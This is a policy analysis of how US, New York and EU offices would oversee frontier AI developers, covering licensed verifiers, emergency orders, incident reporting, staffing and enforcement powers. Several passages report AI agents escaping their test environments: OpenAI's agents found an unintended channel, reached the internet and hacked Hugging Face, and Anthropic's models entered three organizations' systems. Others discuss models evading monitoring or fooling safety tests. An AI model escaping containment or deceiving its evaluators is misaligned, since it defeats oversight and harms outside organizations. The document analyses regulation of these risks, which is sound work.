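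A very large developer would then choose a licensed IVO and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If an IVO later learns something that overturns an earlier favorable finding, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

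The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that companies would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, and that they have a strong incentive to do so. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the IVO report, so an unfavorable report would embarrass the developer, but it would not stop a launch.

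An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order. The referral bypasses the Under Secretary, but the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting on it.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license on several grounds, including a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO loses its license too if models it verified turn out to have lacked acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to make the fixes it recommended.

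An office that cannot assess models itself would have to assess the organizations that do. Under the revocation rule, the Under Secretary would also have to assess a verified model, or at least decide between rival assessments of it, to determine that it fell short. Hadfield and Clark's design avoids much of this problem where the government can measure outcomes. If a private regulator oversees delivery drones, for example, officials can count the crashes. But catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge verification this way. Five years without one could reflect either excellent verification or poor verification and good luck, so the office would have to evaluate the IVOs' methods directly.

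Developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers. Because few companies would meet the very large threshold, an IVO could lose much of its income with one client. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It also removes one of the usual reasons for a private auditor to be careful by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

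Supporters expect competition to help. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers and a starting point for closing the gap between models' capabilities and people's ability to control them. Supporters can also answer the objection about expertise more directly, because evaluating a written method is easier than inventing one. Officials could compare several applicants' plans, take advice from the expert panels, and order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings. Each year, Congress's Government Accountability Office would examine how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

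This is a good argument for a small office over a large one. A dozen capable people could probably supervise four or five IVOs, but they could not do all the testing themselves. However, comparing IVOs works only if several exist, and when two disagree about a model, someone in government still has to work out which is right. The benefit-and-risk test is also the same for everyone, so competition among verifiers would not make it easier to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in 100 chance.

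### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act over the Under Secretary's objection.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence.

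To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, supported by a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The expiry date therefore forces the government to look at the evidence again, but does not by itself guarantee that anyone in the department can interpret that evidence.

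The bill requires little technical analysis. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for one, and no provision requires the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who never published methods could keep a model off the market for months without a technical assessment. The written reasons would still have to survive a federal court's review under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims until a final order existed.

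Even so, the procedure is a large improvement on the letter that Anthropic received in June. Every order would have to describe the source of the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary.

It is less certain that the bill would have prevented that letter. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, so Commerce could argue that the rule would not cover a similar letter. The developer could answer that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the real reason, and that the rule therefore applied.

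### Keeping the rules current

The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules at least once a year and update them where necessary. No such duty applies to the rules on IVOs or on substantial modifications, although changes in technology could make them outdated just as quickly.

At least every two years, the Under Secretary would also review the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, and publish the conclusion. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress would therefore not have to amend the law each time frontier training runs get bigger, and the office could not extend its own reach to smaller companies.

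It is also hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions that the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, leave out the rest, and take into account gains in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is normally a reason to lower a computing threshold. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have no authority over it, even with a full understanding of the danger.

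### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not advanced in its original form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only its introduction and referral to two committees as of early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September, Obernolte told an audience that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that Congress might combine the pieces of the old draft for a floor vote in December.

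Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan released a summary on November 19, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of the changes described in these accounts concerns the Under Secretary's qualifications, staff or budget.

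The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, and its supporters will then have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. In March, the White House urged Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, but it has since become much more active in overseeing frontier models.

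Trahan's rewrite would also keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, and potentially the state officials who enforce them, in case the federal office turns out to be weak. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws as the targets. ARI complained that this ban had no end date. Under the ban, states could not step in if the Under Secretary's office failed to hire anyone who understood the reports it received.

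## New York's office for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would override parts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power over frontier developers to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Unlike the proposed Under Secretary, DIGIT has reliable funding. But its rules will mostly concern what companies must disclose, and it has no right to test their models.

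Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act in December 2025. It required developers to test each frontier model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm but did not define how much risk was unreasonable, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It dropped the testing duty and largely copied California's disclosure law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that California's approach also seemed less likely to provoke the industry. An expert office could have defined "unreasonable risk", but under the amended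 Act DIGIT does not have to.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the RAISE Act creates its regulator in a list of definitions. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) places the office within DFS, where it reports to the superintendent. The Act sets no qualifications for the office's head or staff.

### What DIGIT can require by rule

The office's rulemaking power comes from the two sentences of section 1429. The first authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The second lets it "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that it thinks would help safety and transparency. The examples are information about what follows an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending safety frameworks to the office. The signed law, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), has the same wording as the amending bill,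 Senate Bill 8828.

"As needed" lets DIGIT decide when to make a rule and how detailed to make it. It probably doesn't let DIGIT set technical safety standards, because a rule must still implement something in the Act, and the Act mostly concerns documents. For example, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but no provision sets a maximum level of risk for a model. DIGIT could specify how fully a framework must describe tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, since the Act already requires a description "in detail", but it could not easily ban the release of models that score above a set limit on those tests.

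Governor Hochul has said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Under section 1429, DIGIT could probably require developers to report whether they can shut a model down quickly, but requiring them to build a kill switch would probably take a new law.

Section 1429 could be read more broadly, because it mentions safety as well as transparency. A framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. DIGIT might issue a rule listing the standards that every framework has to discuss, which would put pressure on companies to adopt them. But the legislature removed a safety test from the Act, and a developer could cite that decision in court to challenge any rule that would restore one.

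Writing reporting rules also requires technical judgment. If DIGIT asked only for "test results", a company could send a hundred pages of scores. Officials would learn more by asking how long the testers spent trying to make the model misbehave and whether its safeguards were switched off at the time. To write those questions, someone at DIGIT has to know how such tests go wrong.

Each extra requirement would also add to the differences between states. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that the Act already creates friction for developers by departing from California's law. DIGIT can reduce some of this friction by letting developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. It must withdraw that permission if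 the federal standard no longer qualifies.

### What DIGIT will receive

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but DIGIT doesn't have to review their reports.

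Many serious events would not qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model, the developer might have no duty to tell DIGIT until someone was hurt. Deception by a model can count without an injury if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, which are much the same conditions as in the FRONTIER Act.

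The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face would have been a difficult case. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. If a similar incident in 2027 injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the agents' behavior met the test for deception. To challenge a developer's view that it did not, DIGIT would need to hear about the incident from someone else and understand the technical record.

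Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. DFS guidance gives them 30 days after the end of each quarter to send it, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but a company can agree on a different schedule with the office.

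Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The Act specifies that the statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but lists nothing about its models. Another clause requires the statement to include "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could try to require more.

DIGIT does not automatically receive some of the most useful documents. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new or substantially modified model, a report summarizing their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details from both. They must keep the redacted material for five years, but the Act doesn't require them to show it to DIGIT. DIGIT could partly solve this with a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably require the full text,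 because the Act permits redactions in the documents that developers publish.

### Checking a low-risk summary

Suppose a large developer spends the second quarter of 2027 using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. By the end of July, it sends DIGIT a two-page summary. The developer's staff have assessed whether the model could evade their monitoring and judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low.

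DIGIT can compare the summary with the developer's published framework. If the developer promised in the framework to test for sabotage and the summary doesn't mention such a test, officials have found a possible violation. They can also compare the summary with the previous quarter's, other companies' filings, and any incident reports or employee tips.

These checks can reveal a contradiction, but they can't show whether the testing was any good. To judge that, officials would need to know how hard the testers pushed the model, what access the model had to the company's systems, and whether it recognized that it was in a test. DIGIT would have to ask the developer for this information. The Act requires the developer to name a contact person responsible for "receiving inquiries", but does not expressly require the developer to answer them.

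The Act also does not let DIGIT demand the test logs, run the model or send in an inspector. DIGIT could adopt a rule requiring later summaries to cover the missing points, but that would not help with this one.

If officials suspected that the summary was misleading, they could pass it to the state Attorney General. State attorneys general can subpoena documents and compel testimony, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. New York's Attorney General could sue the developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. This exemption would probably cover a developer that ran the best available test and sincerely believed the result, even if the model had fooled the test.

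Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they are harder to police because the Attorney General's penalties under the Act apply only to large developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could hide an incident without facing those penalties.

### Staff, money and enforcement

DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, when Hochul announced Marc Gilman as deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches the subject at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler. This experience is useful for getting companies to register and file on time. To judge a test for sabotage, DIGIT will also need people who have built or tested frontier models. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DFS employees with expertise in cybersecurity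 and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months.

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT a way to pay its staff by requiring large developers to cover all the costs of administering the law in pro rata shares (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, Public.Law). If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe a share. But the Act doesn't provide for special salaries or faster hiring, so DIGIT may still struggle to recruit AI researchers.

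After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. This is the only penalty DIGIT can impose itself. It comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Act also forbids large developers to develop or operate frontier models in New York without a current statement, which should matter more to them than the fine.

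DIGIT will also get outside help reviewing safety frameworks from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched at Binghamton University in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute to the center. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of its co-chairs, said in CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that the center could work on preventing agents from escaping their test environments, a problem companies have not solved either.

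The center could reduce DIGIT's expertise gap fairly quickly but would do less about the information gap. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. DIGIT could try to share its confidential summaries with the center, because the Act lets it send them to "other governmental entities", which might include a center at a state university. DIGIT would still have to restrict access to authorized people.

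Attorney General Letitia James is building a separate enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced it on November 17 and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The unit will also provide technical expertise to other investigations, but Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that her office was looking for attorneys to staff it.

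This arrangement separates the officials who read the filings from those who can compel evidence, so the two offices will have to work closely. The Act requires DIGIT to consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate. James also runs a whistleblower portal for tech workers, which may bring in facts that companies leave out of their filings.

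### Why a financial regulator

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) already collects confidential information from powerful companies. The law firm Jones Walker notes DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and contrasts the department with California's choice, the Office of Emergency Services. A new agency would have needed time to build secure filing systems and learn how to deal with companies that miss deadlines.

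DFS has a mixed record of processing filings. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, it described extensive backlogs in each division. It began tracking every filing more than 60 days old and cleared more than 11,000 banking and insurance filings in a year. The department can evidently handle a large volume, and DIGIT will receive far fewer documents. But if staff took 60 days to read a quarterly AI summary, the next quarter would be well under way.

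Experience with banks may also be only partly useful for overseeing AI companies. Bank supervisors oversee particular companies continuously, with wide access and discretion. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT regular filings but not that access. Bank examiners can draw on long experience of failed loans and failed banks, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

DIGIT will have other work too. Hochul's original proposal had it coordinate policy on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT's few technical staff could spend much of their time on these more familiar problems.

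DFS is a sensible agency to administer the current Act, which mainly requires disclosure. It would be a riskier choice if the legislature later let DIGIT set limits on dangerous capabilities, unless the office had first hired people who could defend those limits.

### Sharing reports and changing the law

Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would not require new legislation. Officials in those states could then learn about risks from unreleased models, and a state with better technical staff might notice something that DIGIT had missed.

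Officials who receive the reports would see only what developers had told New York. Sharing the reports also increases the risk of leaks. The Act exempts them from New York's freedom-of-information law, but officials in another state may have to release them under that state's law. DIGIT may consider trade secrets and security before sharing a report.

Starting January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. The report must include anonymized, combined information about incidents, relevant developments, and any changes to the Act that DIGIT recommends. WRFA describes it as a public report, although the Act only requires DIGIT to send it to these officials. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymized incident may be easy to trace to the company involved. DIGIT must also leave out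 anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, so lawmakers may see a recommendation without all the evidence behind it.

DIGIT can still use the regular report to ask for stronger powers. If developers refuse to answer questions about their summaries in 2027, it could recommend a right to demand documents or test models. It could also propose changing the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which the Act fixes. The legislature does not have to respond, and DIGIT has no general duty to review its own rules.

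## The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

Unlike New York's office, the EU AI Office can demand a developer's internal records, test a model itself, and order a company to take a model off the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. But only about 40 people work in the unit that oversees the most capable models, and lawyers disagree about whether the powers apply to a model that a company is still testing.

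The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI products, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). Article 53 of the Act requires developers of such models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, frontier models) to test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents.

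These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or require access to models until August 2, 2026. Before that date, it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

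### Documents, tests and orders

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work. Officials could therefore ask for the test logs behind a summary that reports low risk, which New York's DIGIT office has no clear right to do.

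Under *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Its own staff can do the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The company must give access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, "including source code".

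A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, so source code alone would tell evaluators little. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let it request the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot copy the test questions.

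According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, built on the same company's model. However, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give it no equivalent right when it investigates the model itself.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an office that cannot run a convincing evaluation cannot use this power, however dangerous the model is. As Christoph explains, the company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

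The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. The European power is narrower in this respect than the American one, since the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did not accuse the company of breaking any rule. The Commission would find it hard to use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had met all its obligations.

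### Fines

A developer that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million applies to companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems, though Christoph gives it for these offenses.

For other breaches, such as failing to assess a systemic risk or defying an order under Article 93, the ceiling is also 3% or €15 million. A company therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to hand over evidence of a more serious breach. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The fines that DIGIT can impose itself are tiny by comparison.

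The Commission must find that the breach was intentional or negligent. It must also send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and let the company see the documents the Commission relied on. A developer with good engineers and lawyers will use this stage to challenge the Commission's technical evidence, so the Office needs people who can defend it.

### The people who use the powers

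The AI Office's A3 unit oversees the most capable models. It had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives the figure as 37. A Commission official told Dagens PS that the whole office had about 145 staff (*EU blir världens AI-polis*).

Newer figures suggest little growth. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on July 31 that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined A3, it would have roughly doubled. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the New York Times still found about 40 people in the safety unit in late September. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet arrived, or AP may have been describing the existing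 team.

If ten developers needed close attention, a staff of 37 could assign fewer than four people to each, even with nobody working on guidelines or legal disputes. Pour Demain, a policy organization, has recommended at least 160 staff for overseeing general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. These figures are rough because nobody has much experience of how many people this work takes, but both are several times the present size of A3.

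The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while the Commission was preparing the rules it now enforces. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, filled in. In January 2026, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming prices and technology funding. He had no direct experience in AI safety. That is a weakness when an engineer from a leading lab disputes a finding, but the unit also needs someone who knows how to take a case through the Commission, and Delescluse can rely on specialists for technical questions.

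Some of those specialists are strong, including Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety and came from Google. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute. But the team is so small that a few departures matter a great deal. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. At least two people moved from the Office to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

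Pay is an obstacle to recruitment. Job postings that Transformer looked at in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more, whereas the British institute can pay above normal civil service rates. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

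A bigger budget would not remove the citizenship rule or shorten the procedure. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues that the Commission needs both money and a different administrative approach, including competitive salaries and secure contracts. Recruitment can be slow. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

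Recent amendments to the AI Act added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. These cases may be easier to investigate than loss of control, and they could take up much of the Office's time.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel in June 2026. Their fields include frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and social impact, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Abate. Members serve in a personal capacity for 24-month terms that the Commission can renew, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*.

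The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to have current scientific or technical expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. It does not set the same expertise requirement for the officials who run the AI Office.

Nationality also affects who is selected. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) describes how member states pressed the Commission to accept national quotas. At least 80% of the experts, or 48 of the 60, must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Every member state should have at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. No country may have more than three.

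Zenner, who works for Voss, doubted that small states such as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for this work. He wanted people who had tested models outside the leading companies, and he warned against "a panel of retirees". The quotas probably kept some specialists off the panel, though prominent researchers still joined. Their effect depends on how often the Commission used the exception, which the published list of names does not show.

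Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because many of the best researchers have taken grants from AI companies or contracts to probe their models for weaknesses. Zenner thought this was acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial.

The rules are more specific when the Commission appoints an expert, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The model's developer can object in writing, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

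A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, since the Commission only has to take it into account. A strict ban would be simpler but could exclude many of the few people who have tested an unreleased frontier model. The Office has also published a workshop report on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the Office's staff.

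#### Qualified alerts

The panel's strongest formal tool is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send one to the Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter systemic-risk rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

After an alert, the Commission may demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. It can also start an evaluation without an alert. An alert still makes a warning hard to ignore, because 60 independent scientists will have put their reasons in writing. If Commission officials then did nothing and the danger proved real, they would have to explain why they had not acted. CAISI's staff had no comparable procedure in June 2026.

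#### Part-time experts and permanent staff

The panel has already shown that it can write useful questions for AI companies. After a special meeting on October 9, members contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Asking for every case is useful because companies may otherwise discuss only the incidents they have already made public. A few good researchers can draft such questions in an afternoon.

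Reading the answers and following them up takes much longer. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would supply 120 working days a month, about as much as six full-time officials. That would be a real addition to a unit of 37, but the time would be split among many people with other jobs. Officials in Brussels would still have to decide what to ask them, give them secure access to confidential files, and turn their advice into a decision that can withstand a court challenge.

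Outside experts are better suited to evaluations, which have a clear beginning and end, than to continuous monitoring. The Commission can appoint panel members without another selection procedure, and a specialist in biological weapons might spend three weeks on a single model. Monitoring is a poor fit because a developer can change a model several times between panel meetings, and the members were still working out the scope of their first projects at their second regular meeting, on November 23. The panel can cover for missing specialists on particular questions, but it can't replace permanent staff who know each company and notice when something has changed.

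### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One group of requests concerned safety, including protection against theft and misuse, independent evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. A second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

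The summaries are a sensible early target for an office with few engineers, because an official doesn't need to test anything to see whether a company has published one. Assessing the safety answers requires much more judgment. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against putting all the Office's resources into cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks were in the headlines. With so few staff, the Commission has to leave some risks largely to the companies.

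In October, the Commission began examining cases from that summer in which AI models had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations after Irregular, a testing partner, accidentally left them with real internet access. By November 24, the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies.

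On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or announced a model evaluation under Article 92.

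Four months is not long for a Commission investigation. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to a fine in the first year. But a model can become obsolete in that time, and Voss has complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit fast-moving technology. Each case against an American company also risks retaliation from the Trump administration, a political problem that hiring more engineers would not solve.

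The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September, it would not say which models it might test. Until those environments work, the Office has a legal right to a model's weights but may lack a safe place to run the model.

### Models that are still in testing

The escapes raised a legal problem that better staffing cannot fix. As quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to that model, and that the Commission therefore cannot punish OpenAI for how it tested the model.

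A Commission official said that the AI Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court fights. That reading fits the law's purpose, since a hacked European company suffers the same damage from a research model as from a commercial one. It is harder to reconcile with the text, because the Act's exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a model that escapes onto the internet has not been put on sale.

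The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models that the Act covers. The Commission could build a case if a released model was involved in an escape, or if the companies tested released models under the same poor safeguards. The courts would still have to decide how much "development" covers, given that the definition of a model excludes early research.

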